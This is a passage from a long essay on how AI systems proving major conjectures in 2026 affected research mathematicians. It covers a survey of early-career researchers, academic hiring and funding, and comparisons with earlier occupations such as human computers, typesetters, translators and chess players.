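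The two studies are compatible because the Danish one mainly covers workers already in their jobs, while the American one found the decline among people starting their careers. Employers can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss people, especially when they are unsure how much difference a new technology will make.

The payroll records show that fewer young people work in exposed occupations, but not what they are doing instead. When the telephone companies stopped hiring young operators, offices and restaurants hired young women instead, except where the Depression was at its worst. In the case of AI, it will take records that follow individuals for several years to learn whether the young people who did not become programmers found other jobs that pay about as well.

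## What AI has changed for research mathematicians so far

In less than one year, AI went from having little effect on research mathematics to proving the Riemann hypothesis. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) recalls telling audiences as late as January that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics. By comparison, AT&T took almost sixty years to switch its customers to dial telephones.

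Because the change is so recent, there is much more evidence of what AI has proved than of what has happened to mathematicians' jobs.

### Who can prove theorems now

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published research problems to test AI, in a project called First Proof. By the time they posted the solutions eight days later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported surprisingly good results from unreleased models.

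On May 20 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 problem about how many pairs of dots on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Many mathematicians consider this the first major AI breakthrough in their field, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said he would have accepted the answer in any journal "without hesitation". Within a week, researchers had adapted the model's technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

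On July 19, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939, with a counterexample short enough to tweet. Others had verified it by the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Howlett (2026) thinks that a few months earlier, such a result would have been enough to get a young mathematician a tenure-track job, which can become permanent (*Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*).

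Some people got results with very little effort. In July, Dmitry Rybin, a start-up founder, asked ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough" and prodded it after each failure until it disproved a hypothesis about network flows. In August, Anthropic announced that an employee had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. After prompts such as "keep going", Claude proved something new about a related problem. According to the Post, the employee had no formal background in mathematics. But two of Anthropic's mathematicians then had to examine the work to understand what was new in it.

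On September 8 OpenAI solved a problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Tristan Buckmaster, a specialist at New York University, had been making steady progress with the same strategy, working with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and several AI models. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on the problem after learning of their method, which OpenAI denies. Either way, OpenAI solved it before a leading specialist who was already using AI. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a stronger result.

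On October 6, OpenAI published solutions to more than 370 problems. Most came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

The Riemann hypothesis took more work. Alpöge guided Claude through repeated attempts over months, and on November 20 he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. About a month earlier, Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). Volunteers confirmed the proof in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they used two independent tools to check that the code proved the right statement, then ran several programs to check the proof itself. Human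 referees would probably have needed years, because a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages.

Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used a Wikipedia list to count the famous open problems solved each year. Mathematicians solved about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. The list is a crude measure, but the change is too big to be explained by how the list was compiled.

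By the end of November, mathematicians were no longer the only ones who could prove conjectures, even the hardest ones. The best results mostly came from AI companies, which employ mathematicians and have models that others cannot use. Having an expert direct the work still seemed to help with the Riemann hypothesis, but hundreds of lesser problems needed only one prompt each.

### What AI still did badly

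By July, AI had mostly found counterexamples, and some mathematicians took comfort in that. Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, said that finding the Jacobian counterexample was exactly what he would expect AI to be able to do, and that it taught mathematicians much less than a proof would. Their comfort was reasonable at the time, but it did not survive the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio.

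Complaints about the writing have lasted longer. In August Melanie Matchett Wood, who helped prepare a human-written version of the unit distance result, told the Post that the top models explain the easy parts of an argument at length and rush through the hard parts. Later that month Alpöge and Claude produced a paper of nearly 100 pages on the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, and Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford told Quanta Magazine that the paper was very poorly written. In the fall, a young researcher reported losing several weeks to an AI-generated paper so unclear that even its human authors could not explain it.

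The November results were no easier to read. Alpöge released no readable paper with the Riemann proof, only a four-page announcement and the code, and Pagel described most of OpenAI's hundreds of results as unintelligible to humans. Newer models might be able to write more clearly than these papers suggest, since a company in a hurry to announce something may not ask its model for a better explanation. Several young mathematicians say AI already helps them understand other people's papers much faster. AI seems to be better at explaining established mathematics than its own new arguments.

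It is harder to tell whether AI can develop new theory. One of OpenAI's August results filled a gap between two papers by Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun, who quickly published a simpler version that went further. Thom said that the problem-solving was clever but that the new concepts had come from people working through the proof. On September 4 Tao said the tools had become "far better at gaining answers than gaining insight". He explained that people no longer have to understand a difficult question to answer it (Saunders, 2026, *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary*).

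Thom and Tao said this before the Riemann proof, which may contain new theory. Pagel thinks the proof's 17 million lines almost certainly contain a new technique or a new connection between fields, but no human has read them. On November 25 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity, developed over months of close work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is at least an attempt at new theory, though a person was involved throughout.

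### Who pays mathematicians

Almost nobody pays mathematicians directly for theorems. Most research mathematicians work at universities, which pay their salaries largely from tuition fees and, at public universities, from state budgets. In return they teach, and many of their students are future engineers or economists who need calculus or statistics. Research grants pay for conferences, visits, some postdocs and graduate students, and part of professors' salaries. Endowments support a few posts with little or no teaching.

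Two recent job advertisements show how closely teaching and research are linked. Swarthmore College wants a visiting assistant professor for fall 2027 who has an active research program and will teach four courses a year, according to the National Association of Mathematicians' *Job announcements* (2026). The University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Job Openings* include a three-year research post funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of American mathematics, but the person hired will also teach two courses a year.

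Industry is the other large employer, and AI companies now compete for very good mathematicians. Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July and announced at the same time that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. Ken Ono left academia for the start-up Axiom Math. In September, according to Quanta Magazine, he warned an audience of about 150 at Berkeley that students might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. AI companies that recruit mathematicians at this level may have little need for the average graduate.

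Teaching paid most of the salaries, but hiring depended largely on proofs. Committees at research universities could not easily judge how good a young mathematician was, so they looked at what the candidate had proved. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour, sometimes with no human help. They want committees to stop treating papers as decisive evidence of ability and to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations. So AI has made the usual way of choosing mathematicians less reliable, even where the number of jobs has not changed.

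The demand for teaching only partly protects mathematicians' jobs. Suppose a university offers 120 mathematics courses a year. If each professor teaches three and spends the rest of the time on research, the university needs 40 professors. If it decides that the research is no longer worth paying for and asks each professor to teach six, it needs only 20 for the same number of students. Tenured professors would probably keep their jobs, but the university could stop replacing those who retire.

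Even before AI, there were too few research posts for everyone with a doctorate. If each of the roughly 6,100 faculty in American doctoral departments in the mid-1990s had stayed for 30 years, about 200 posts would have opened each year for some 1,200 new graduates, so at most one in six could have had a long career there. More recently, the NSF has counted about 2,000 doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics, according to Saunders. Nobody knows how many people in the world have a mathematics doctorate, but Saunders finds a guess of 250,000 plausible.

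### What young mathematicians expect

The best evidence of how young mathematicians are responding to AI comes from Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. They thought famous professors with secure jobs had dominated the discussion. They first surveyed graduate students in their own department, MIT mathematics, then opened a second survey to graduate students and postdocs anywhere. The second survey ran from September 17 to October 8, and colleagues shared it through department mailing lists and group chats.

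The survey received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. About 85 percent were from graduate students and the rest from postdocs, and most respondents worked in pure mathematics. The questions covered careers, motivation, AI use, and whether respondents would still want the job if it consisted mainly of proof digestion, the work of making a checked proof widely understood.

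Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) and Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, report these results:

| Question | Gloomier answer | More hopeful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | Lower: 70 percent | Higher: 9 percent |
| Getting a tenure-track job | Harder: 76 percent | Easier: 7 percent |
| Motivation to do research | Less: 77 percent | More: 10 percent |
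| Using AI for research | Dislike it: 55 percent | Like it: 31 percent |

Radar Digital also reports that 81 percent had considered changing their plans because of AI. Only 8 percent had decided to change them, and 56 percent were undecided.

The figure that got the most attention was the 69.9 percent of respondents, about 186 people, who said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Respondents reported only whether the chance had gone up or down over the previous couple of months, not by how much, so a student who went from 90 percent sure to 80 percent gave the same answer as one who had given up. The question did not mention AI, and although the rest of the survey made the subject obvious, some people may also have been thinking of budget cuts. Many of the 186 would never have had a permanent research post anyway.

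Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check rather than rigorous data collection. Upset people may have been more likely to answer. American universities award 2,000 doctorates a year in these subjects, and each takes five or six years, so they must have at least 10,000 doctoral students. The survey reached roughly 2 percent of them. Nearly all the answers came in before OpenAI's release of October 6, and all came in before the Riemann proof. Opinion may have become gloomier since then, but Romero thinks students might become more optimistic once things settle down.

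Even with these limits, the answers are strikingly negative. By comparison, only 29 percent of the Quebec translators surveyed in late 2025 said AI was making them think of leaving. The questions were different, but it makes sense that graduate students would reconsider more readily than experienced translators, since students have less to lose by changing careers and no established reputation to protect them.

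In their written answers, respondents described how their daily work had changed. One had decided against at least two projects because AI might solve the problem after they had spent months on it. Another said it was no longer possible to publish partial results, because someone else might quickly use AI to solve the whole problem. Some had stopped talking openly about unfinished work. After members of one laboratory described their research to a visiting student, the student privately sent the head of the lab an AI-generated proof that solved one of the problems.

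Many mathematicians use AI because they are afraid of falling behind. Of the subscribers who said how they paid, 62 percent used their own money. DeepTech reports that about 17 percent of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. One doctoral student avoided AI in order to learn to solve problems, but had fewer publications than students who used it and worried how this would look to employers. According to Avigad, the preprint server arXiv has since limited authors to two papers a month, but a hiring committee can still prefer the candidate with more publications.

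Some respondents worked faster with AI and enjoyed having more time for the larger questions. Others found it useless, including one who gave it a simple lemma (a minor result needed for a larger proof) and got a faulty proof and no references. Another respondent hoped that new results would count for less in future, because the pressure to publish had been bad for mathematics long before AI.

A good salary would not solve the problem for everyone. In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), an anonymous doctoral student explains why they plan to leave academia after graduating. The student loves spending weeks stuck on a technical problem and does not want a career of organizing and interpreting what machines have found. They say they are not leaving because of job security or because AI is better at mathematics. This is only one person, but clearly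 one for whom the adjacent roles would be consolation work.

### Jobs, grants and applications

Nobody seems to have published a count of mathematics job advertisements for the season that began in fall 2026. Universities are still hiring, Swarthmore and Nebraska among them. But they usually plan posts months in advance, so this year's advertisements are probably weak evidence of how they will respond to the results of September and November.

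If the number does turn out to have fallen, AI will not be the only possible explanation. The academic job market was already poor in several other fields:

- In economics, total listings fell by 20 percent in 2025 and full-time academic posts in the United States by 33 percent, according to figures from the economist John List in Marginal Revolution's *Economics job market update* (2025).
- In political science, there were fewer postings in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, mostly because of a drop in jobs without a route to tenure. The American Political Science Association's *2026 6-Month APSA eJobs Report* (2026) also describes major changes at the NSF in those months.
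- In linguistics, Deal (2026), in *Job market update, fall 2026*, found slightly more professor-track advertisements than in the previous fall, but it was still the third-worst start to an academic year on record. Advertisements had been declining for ten years.

Job advertisements in economics fell before AI began to solve famous mathematical problems, so the fall can't be a reaction to those solutions. The best test for an effect of AI would be whether advertisements fall further in mathematics than in fields like economics. The test would be imperfect, because AI could also reduce hiring in those fields.

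Mathematics has also lost funding, though not because of a judgment that AI had made mathematicians unnecessary. Scientific American's *Math Is Quietly in Crisis over NSF Funding Cuts* reports a 72 percent reduction in federal funding for the subject. The American Mathematical Society (AMS) offered $1 million in emergency grants, which is probably too little, according to the article.

In future, however, AI could become a reason to withhold the money. One survey respondent imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and a postdoc who costs $40,000 a year, and did not trust the administrator to make the right choice. Another thought it equally plausible that universities would need more mathematicians to keep up with AI. So far there is no evidence that funders have cut posts for this reason, but few have had time to set a budget since AI began to solve problems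 at this rate.

Applications to doctoral programs may show an effect sooner than jobs do, because students can respond faster than universities can change their budgets. Enrollments fell in the 1990s, when academic jobs became scarce. Students are now applying to start in fall 2027, and the AMS will be able to count how many do.

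## Which precedents mathematics resembles

Mathematicians on both sides of the argument about their future cite history. Optimists point to the human computers who became programmers, and to chess players, who kept their audience after machines became better than they were. Pessimists answer that society pays mathematicians for different reasons. The earlier cases also differ a good deal from one another.

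| Group | Time the change took | Did the remaining roles need the old skill? | Who paid, and for what | Did demand grow? | What protected incumbents | How long the remaining roles lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human computers | About 25 years at Langley | Checking did; programming needed more | Government agencies, for numbers | Yes, but machines met it | Langley's employment policies | Checking: until people trusted the machines. Programming: still exists |
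| Typesetters and the Linotype | About 20 years | Yes, nearly all of it | Publishers, for pages of type | Yes, greatly | A skill employers needed, and a union | About 90 years |
| Typesetters and the computer | About 4 years in New York, after a long delay | Partly | Publishers, for pages of type | No | Guaranteed jobs in New York, nothing at Wapping | Paste-up: about 20 years |
| Translators | 10 years so far | Yes | Clients, for usable text | Yes, but largely for machine translation | Direct clients and high-stakes texts | Post-editing: 10 years so far, at low rates |
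| Chess and Go professionals | About 10 years in chess, 1 in Go | Yes | Sponsors and fans, for contests between people | Yes, in chess | Bans on engines during play | Playing: still exists. Centaurs: about 10 years |
| Builders of protein prediction methods | About 2 years | Yes, on harder problems | Research funders, for better predictions | It moved to harder problems | Problems with little data | At least 6 years |
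| American mathematicians facing Soviet émigrés | A few years | Yes | Universities, for teaching and research | No, the number of posts hardly changed | Tenure | Research posts still exist |
| Telephone operators | Minutes in any one city, almost 60 years nationally | Yes, for difficult calls | Callers, for connections | Yes | Experience, for the few who stayed | At least 20 years |

### How mathematics compares

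Mathematics most resembles Go and protein structure prediction in how quickly AI advanced. In *How AI is really changing math*, Seale (2026) compares the AI of summer 2025 to an elite high school student and reports that by the following spring it was outdoing top researchers. Chess players had far more time. In *Lessons from Chess*, Leykekhman (2026) recalls that Mikhail Botvinnik, a world champion who also worked on chess programs, expected them to reach master level by 1975. They took more than ten years longer. Leykekhman writes that nobody in mathematics, by contrast, expected the recent advances even a year ago.

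Mathematicians differ most from compositors and translators in what they are paid for. Newspapers paid compositors for type and agencies pay translators for translations, so a machine that made the same thing cheaply competed directly with them. Universities choose mathematicians for their theorems but pay them largely to teach, so AI can take over proving theorems without removing the main reason for their salaries. Chess professionals are the closest parallel, since they became famous for finding good moves but earned their money from contests.

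However, the same arrangement means that mathematicians get little new work when theorems become easier to produce. When typesetting became cheap, newspapers added pages and needed operators to set them. Universities do not pay by the theorem, and in the 1990s the number of research posts hardly changed even though some of the best mathematicians in the world were looking for one. Applied mathematics might resemble newspapers more closely. Leykekhman thinks it is in no danger at the moment, because people can always make a model of a real problem more detailed. This would create jobs only if people did some of the extra modeling themselves.

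Much of the work left to mathematicians, such as explaining AI proofs to other people, still requires years of training, as does much of the work left to translators. Mathematicians are therefore unlikely to lose this work to lower-paid newcomers the way bottle blowers did, but translators' pay fell even though they had the same advantage.

### Tenure

Few of these groups had anything as strong as tenure. The New York printers had guaranteed jobs, but they could only do the work that the newspapers had left for them. A tenured mathematician can choose to go on proving theorems without AI, just as Gordan could carry on with invariants after Hilbert. In *Math after AI*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak notes that universities mostly let other researchers in a field judge the value of someone's work, and that this, together with tenure, leaves scientists with remarkably little direct oversight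 from their employer.

Competition from the Soviet émigrés made young American mathematicians much more likely to stop publishing but had little effect on older ones. Tenure probably explains much of this difference, although older mathematicians could also rely on their reputations and collaborators.

Tenure protects current professors, but it doesn't help people who haven't got it yet or guarantee that a professor who leaves will be replaced. A university that wants fewer mathematicians can wait for them to retire, as the New York publishers did with their printers. It can also stop training new ones. Leykekhman reports that Dartmouth is not accepting applications to its mathematics graduate program for 2027–28, and treats this as a sign of uncertainty in universities. The decision may have had nothing to do with AI, since federal funding for mathematics has also fallen. But it resembles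 the earlier cases in that existing professors keep their jobs while new entrants are turned away.

Outside funding is less secure than tenured posts. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, two people point to a White House report that argues for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and uses AI in mathematics as a case study.

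Of the groups in the table, the Americans who faced Soviet competition are probably the best guide to what will happen to mathematicians in the next few years. They had the same kind of employer, the same protection and the same shortage of posts. But the émigrés competed only in some fields, so an American could move to statistics, whereas AI has produced results in many fields at once. The émigrés also came in a single wave, and they took professorships and taught students. Because AI doesn't fill professorships, it should do less harm to mathematicians' employment, at least until universities decide they need fewer mathematicians.

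### Were the human computers promoted?

Dutykh argues from the history of human computers that applied mathematicians have nothing to fear from AI. When machines took over arithmetic, the discipline received what Dutykh calls "a promotion" to designing algorithms and proving that they converge, meaning that their answers get ever closer to the true one.

This describes the discipline well. The evidence that it also describes the people in it is much weaker, since most of the human computers who worked in Philadelphia during the war never became programmers.

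The mathematician Nilima Nigam objects to this kind of comparison in *On analogies, parallels and thought experiments*. According to Dutykh, Nigam argues that calculators took over tasks that had no value when done by hand, while AI is taking over the parts of the work that mathematicians value most. Dutykh replies that Langley's human computers did value their work, and that their profession rose to a higher level anyway. Dutykh accepts Nigam's further point that mathematicians need to manage the transition deliberately.

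The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because people can value a job for its pay and independence and still be glad to get rid of the task itself. Betty Jean Jennings found hand calculation repetitive and was delighted to leave it for ENIAC.

Mathematicians have reacted very differently. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, said that he cried on the night of OpenAI's October release. "They have annihilated my field of research," he said, as quoted in Derek Thompson's *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (2026). Steven Strogatz of Cornell spoke of "enormous grief", but said he was also exhilarated on some days. These are only two well-known professors, but most of the young mathematicians in the September survey had also lost some of their motivation. Lee Sedol, who gave up professional Go while he could still win tournaments, is a better precedent for this reaction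 than anyone at Langley.

At the end of August, Duminil-Copin (2026) conceded in *Care for a little more AI?* that the best models were far better than he was at many mathematical tasks, and asked whether his subject really needed a rapid spread of AI-generated proofs. His main example was a conjecture about percolation, the study of how connected clusters form at random. Dutykh notes that three days later Claude produced a proof of the conjecture, with a formal version in Lean.

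Dutykh's argument is mainly about applied mathematics, where it is stronger. Pure mathematicians orient themselves by great conjectures, which Duminil-Copin calls lighthouses, and once AI proves a conjecture it can no longer guide them. Applied mathematicians think of their work as a service, and many have job titles such as engineer or actuary. A solved problem is good news for whoever needed the answer. Schreiber makes a similar distinction in *Math in the Age of AI*, where he says the steam engine put people who cared about horses out of business but enormously helped those who cared about transport.

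Many mathematicians value doing mathematics for its own sake. Jacob Tsimerman has said that he does mathematics largely because he enjoys it and is good at it, and that people who mainly like solving problems might not want to continue if they had none left to solve.

In his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*, Jordan Ellenberg made a more general version of the promotion argument. He argued that when a laptop can do a calculation, mathematicians stop calling it mathematics and find something harder to do. In July 2026, Understanding AI found that many mathematicians still held similar views. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected people to come up with the theories while AI handled the technical details. He thought people would redefine "technical" as AI improved.

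Experts have often moved on to other work after machines took over a task. *Where will all the papers go?* (Craven, 2026) describes how mathematicians used to look for a paper by going through the printed volumes of *Mathematical Reviews* one year at a time. Computers made this much quicker, and mathematicians found other uses for the time. But each time a task was automated, there was a harder level of work that machines could not yet do. In 1946 that work was programming, and people had decades to make careers in it. Deng identifies building theories as the next level. Tsimerman doubts that machines will remain unable to do it, because people once said that AI would speak but never do mathematics, and then that it would win contests but never do research.

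### Does society pay for people or for results?

Häggström believes that chess survived because human players are the point of the game, and that mathematics may not have the same protection. Taxpayers support mathematics because engineers and economists use it. Someone crossing a bridge wants it to hold and does not much care whether a person or an AI did the mathematics. Once AI does the mathematics better and more cheaply, society has little reason to pay people to do it.

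Häggström doubts that mathematics could present itself as an art instead. People already object to subsidizing opera because its audience is small, and the audience for a beautiful new proof consists of specialists in one subfield.

Translation supports Häggström's view, since clients who only needed a usable text quickly accepted one from a machine. But most pure mathematics has never been useful in this way. Shalit (2026) writes in *What's not new* that even some of the most celebrated results matter only to a handful of other mathematicians. Papers that contradict each other can stand for more than ten years without affecting anyone. If society had demanded a use for each result, it would have stopped paying Shalit's colleagues long ago.

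Häggström argues that pure mathematics depends on the reputation of the rest of mathematics, and would lose almost all its funding if mathematics as a whole were not so useful. Leykekhman expects funders to start asking what pure mathematicians produce. One traditional answer is that if even 1 percent of their research turns out to be useful, it pays for everything else, but Leykekhman considers this unsupported and no longer sufficient. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) also predicts that the market forces of applied mathematics will take over pure mathematics.

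Noah Smith, an economics blogger, draws the opposite conclusion from similar facts in *The end of the age of heroes*. He argues that a society that AI has made richer can easily go on paying for people who understand mathematics. He estimates that all the academic mathematicians in the United States together earn at most $4–5 billion a year, roughly what the country spends on Halloween candy. He reasons that society must already be paying for people who understand mathematics, since most of these mathematicians mainly teach and much of the research has no economic use even now.

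But no one decides on the $4–5 billion as a whole. Each university and funder has its own budget, and a professor isn't cheap for them. American mathematicians cost just as small a share of the economy in the early 1990s, yet departments still cut recruitment and foundations refused to help bring in leading Soviet mathematicians.

Smith's argument about teaching is stronger. In *The Dialectical Theorem*, Koberda and Kontorovich (2026) examine how far teaching could support the profession if AI could solve every problem without human help. They also consider an AI that explains mathematics better than any person. Even then, Kontorovich expects most people to want to learn deep mathematics from other people, citing the unpopularity of Zoom lessons during the pandemic. Universities that keep their mathematics departments would then do better than those that close them, and others would notice.

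Chess is a mixed precedent, since engines seem to have replaced teachers of beginners more than coaches of the best players. If mathematics went the same way, universities would keep some advanced teaching but lose many of the introductory courses that now pay for many salaries.

Koberda is more worried. Kontorovich's argument works only if universities do not all cut their departments at the same time, because the damage could take decades to become obvious, and by then there might be too few mathematicians left to train new ones. Something like this has happened in individual fields. The specialists in invariant theory trained few successors. Early in his career, William Thurston quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, but did less well at explaining the ideas behind them, and he unintentionally helped drive other mathematicians out of the field.

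### Patrons from Archimedes to the Cold War

Barak responds to the question of who will pay by pointing out that the source of funding has changed many times. King Hiero II employed Archimedes as an adviser, the Abbasid caliphs supported al-Khwarizmi, and the Medici family supported Galileo. Pierre de Fermat made his living in law. States began to pay for pure research only in the seventeenth century, first through royal academies and later through research universities.

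Mathematicians have also changed their minds about what deserves admiration. In sixteenth-century Italy they won jobs in equation-solving duels, so they kept their formulas secret. Euclid is famous today less for new discoveries than for organizing what people already knew. If mathematicians came to care less about who proves a theorem first, that change would have a precedent.

This history is more reassuring about the survival of mathematics than about mathematicians' jobs, because the old patrons supported very few mathematicians. The profession reached its modern size largely because governments spent heavily on basic science during the Cold War. According to Leykekhman, American universities awarded 160 doctorates in mathematics and statistics in 1949–50 and about 2,000 in 2019–20. The number of universities awarding mathematics doctorates rose from 71 in the early 1950s to 159 in the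 early 1970s. If the main patron changes again, mathematics could continue with a small fraction of today's jobs.

Barak's second argument is about the value of human understanding. Nobody can predict which ideas will turn out to be useful. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that no one had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, and that anyone was unlikely to for many years. But public-key cryptography now depends on number theory, and GPS depends on relativity. Barak argues that research driven by human curiosity has an excellent record, and that even if AI systems could replace it, the benefits of basic science take so long to appear that we couldn't soon tell whether the replacement was working. Barak also thinks people will be able to keep up with AI's discoveries, because they have always invented abstractions that make difficult ideas easier to learn.

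Hardy's mistake is good evidence for funding research without an obvious use, but it doesn't show that people have to do it. Barak's point about the delay is stronger. A university that replaced its mathematicians with AI would see the savings in its next budget, but might not discover for thirty years that it had made a mistake.

### The occupations that survived

People who argue from precedent tend to choose occupations that machines transformed and rarely mention those where people predicted a transformation but little happened. This can make displacement seem more common than it is.

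In 2016, forecasters expected AI to displace radiologists. Ten years later, Autor and Thompson still used radiologists as their example of a job with many tasks. The occupation evidently survived, though this alone doesn't show whether AI affected hiring or pay. Chess has also survived several predictions of its end. According to Leykekhman, José Capablanca, then the world champion, warned in the mid-1920s that too many draws would kill the game. People predicted the end of chess again after Deep Blue.

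Radiology may be a poor guide for mathematicians, because AI already does the core task of mathematics. Chess is more relevant because machines did become better than people at it, and forecasters were wrong only about what would follow. Anyone who predicts the end of mathematics as a profession could make the same mistake.

The evidence is also biased in the other direction because, as with the human computers, historians can most easily trace people who had long careers. Members of the occupations that did change can therefore seem to have fared better than they did.

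### When the machine can learn the next task

Most of the earlier machines did one thing. A Linotype could not paste up a page and AlphaFold cannot grow a crystal, so people could move to a neighboring task and stay there until someone built a machine for that task too, which took about ninety years in the case of Linotype operators.

Present AI systems are more general. Pagel points out that the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared on the same day as the announcement. Mathematicians might have hoped to keep the adjacent role of writing formal proofs, but in this case Claude had already done that too. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, judges that AI is now better than the best mathematicians at both proving and validating results.

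Häggström expects this to continue. Mathematicians have suggested that they could direct AI systems, teach what the systems discover, or decide which results belong in the canon. Häggström agrees with the blogger Fernando Borretti, who found no convincing reason AI should not become better than people at all of these tasks.

AI could still reach a limit on new ideas. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems, told Understanding AI in July that the evidence was consistent both with such a limit and with models going on to do genuinely novel mathematics. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, which makes a low limit less plausible, but its explanations of its new results are still poor.

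If AI keeps improving at neighboring tasks, the durations in the table are probably too long for mathematicians to plan by. Centaurs (teams of a human and a chess engine) had an advantage over engines alone for about ten years, while engines improved only at playing chess. Mathematicians who direct AI or check its work may have less time, unless people specifically want a human to do the work, as they do in chess.

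## The work proposed for mathematicians, and how much of the loss it could make good

Mathematicians already do most of the work people now propose for them. They explain proofs to one another, referee papers, find problems for their students and teach calculus. But research universities hired them mainly for their theorems, and nobody knows how many posts those universities would pay for if theorems no longer counted.

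Etingof and Gerovitch, both of MIT's mathematics department, make a detailed case that mathematicians will still have jobs. They argue that even if AI becomes so good at research that people hardly make a difference, somebody will have to decide which questions matter and explain the answers. They also expect more uses for mathematics, notably in AI safety, and continued demand for human teachers. Donors have endowed some posts specifically for academic mathematics, and universities generally can't spend that money on anything else.

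Matthew Baker, another mathematician, is hopeful even though he expects AI to become at least as creative as the best human mathematicians. He wrote *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* in September 2026, just after OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem. In it he predicted that some mathematicians would manage AI systems, as scientists run a laboratory. Others would make sense of what the systems found and explain it, which would make mathematics more like a liberal art. Baker thinks people will remain an important part of research "for a while, at least".

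### Explaining proofs

According to Panidapu in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Terence Tao divides the work on a proof into generation, verification and digestion. AI can now often do the first two, which leaves mathematicians with digestion, the work of understanding a proof and explaining it. This work would use nearly everything a research mathematician knows, because explaining a proof well requires seeing which steps are hard and which idea makes it work.

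The Riemann proof would give mathematicians plenty to explain. Written out, it would fill more than 250,000 pages, and reading it at 20 pages a day, 250 days a year, would take 50 years. DeepTech reports that mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere have started on a readable guide to the proof in the language of ordinary number theory.

However, mathematicians have never received much credit for explanation. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, describes the old system of rewards in his essay on AI, *The fall of the theorem economy*. He agrees with the Fields medalist William Thurston that mathematics exists to produce understanding, not theorems. But careers depended on theorems, and G. H. Hardy called exposition "work for second-rate minds". Bessis thinks rewarding theorems worked well enough while people needed new concepts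 to solve hard problems, because solving one was good evidence of having found a new concept. AI can now solve these problems without giving people new concepts.

Bessis's career shows how the rewards worked. He never published the paper containing the definitions he considers his most innovative work. Instead, he concentrated on using one of them to settle a well-known conjecture, which made his reputation. He announced another theorem, his favorite, on the last slide of a conference talk but never wrote down a proof. He now thinks that claiming it removed anyone else's reason to write one. Something similar may happen when an AI company publishes a result that hardly anyone can read, because whoever explains it later can't get the credit for discovering it.

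Hiring committees could change this. Moritz Kaßmann, a German mathematician quoted by DeepTech, says that until the end of August, jobs and promotions still depended mainly on who had proved a theorem first. He wants clear explanation to count for more.

The proposed work would also take money. In October the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, announced a $15 million program with OpenAI and Anthropic to pay for workshops, checking AI-assisted results and developing standards. According to DeepTech, one commenter on Tao's blog calculated that the whole sum would support only a few dozen two-year postdocs, and complained that the program mostly helped the companies process their own output.

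AI still explains its own new proofs badly, but it already helps young mathematicians understand other people's papers. If it learns to explain its own proofs well, mathematicians who digest proofs could end up like post-editors, whom many clients stopped paying once the machine's text was good enough.

### Choosing problems and directing AI

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Mark Braverman of Princeton (2026) argues that mathematicians should ask what they want to make happen in mathematics, rather than what will happen to it, because the latter question makes them spectators. Scott Aaronson, who published the essay on his blog, introduces its theme as "a final stronghold for human mathematicians", meaning deciding which mathematics is interesting and worth doing. The Fields medalist Shing-Tung Yau also expects this kind of taste to be the hardest human ability to replace, according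 to DeepTech.

Mathematicians develop taste largely by working on problems. Peter Scholze, another Fields medalist, whom Bessis quotes, says that he cares most about definitions but that nobody can find the right ones by pure thought. He says one has to find the problems that cannot be solved without a new concept. Tao, quoted by Baker, says that pure mathematicians often pose a problem because trying to solve it will develop the field, so an early AI solution that doesn't show how the AI got there can do more harm than good. People who only direct AI might therefore slowly lose the judgment that qualified them to direct it.

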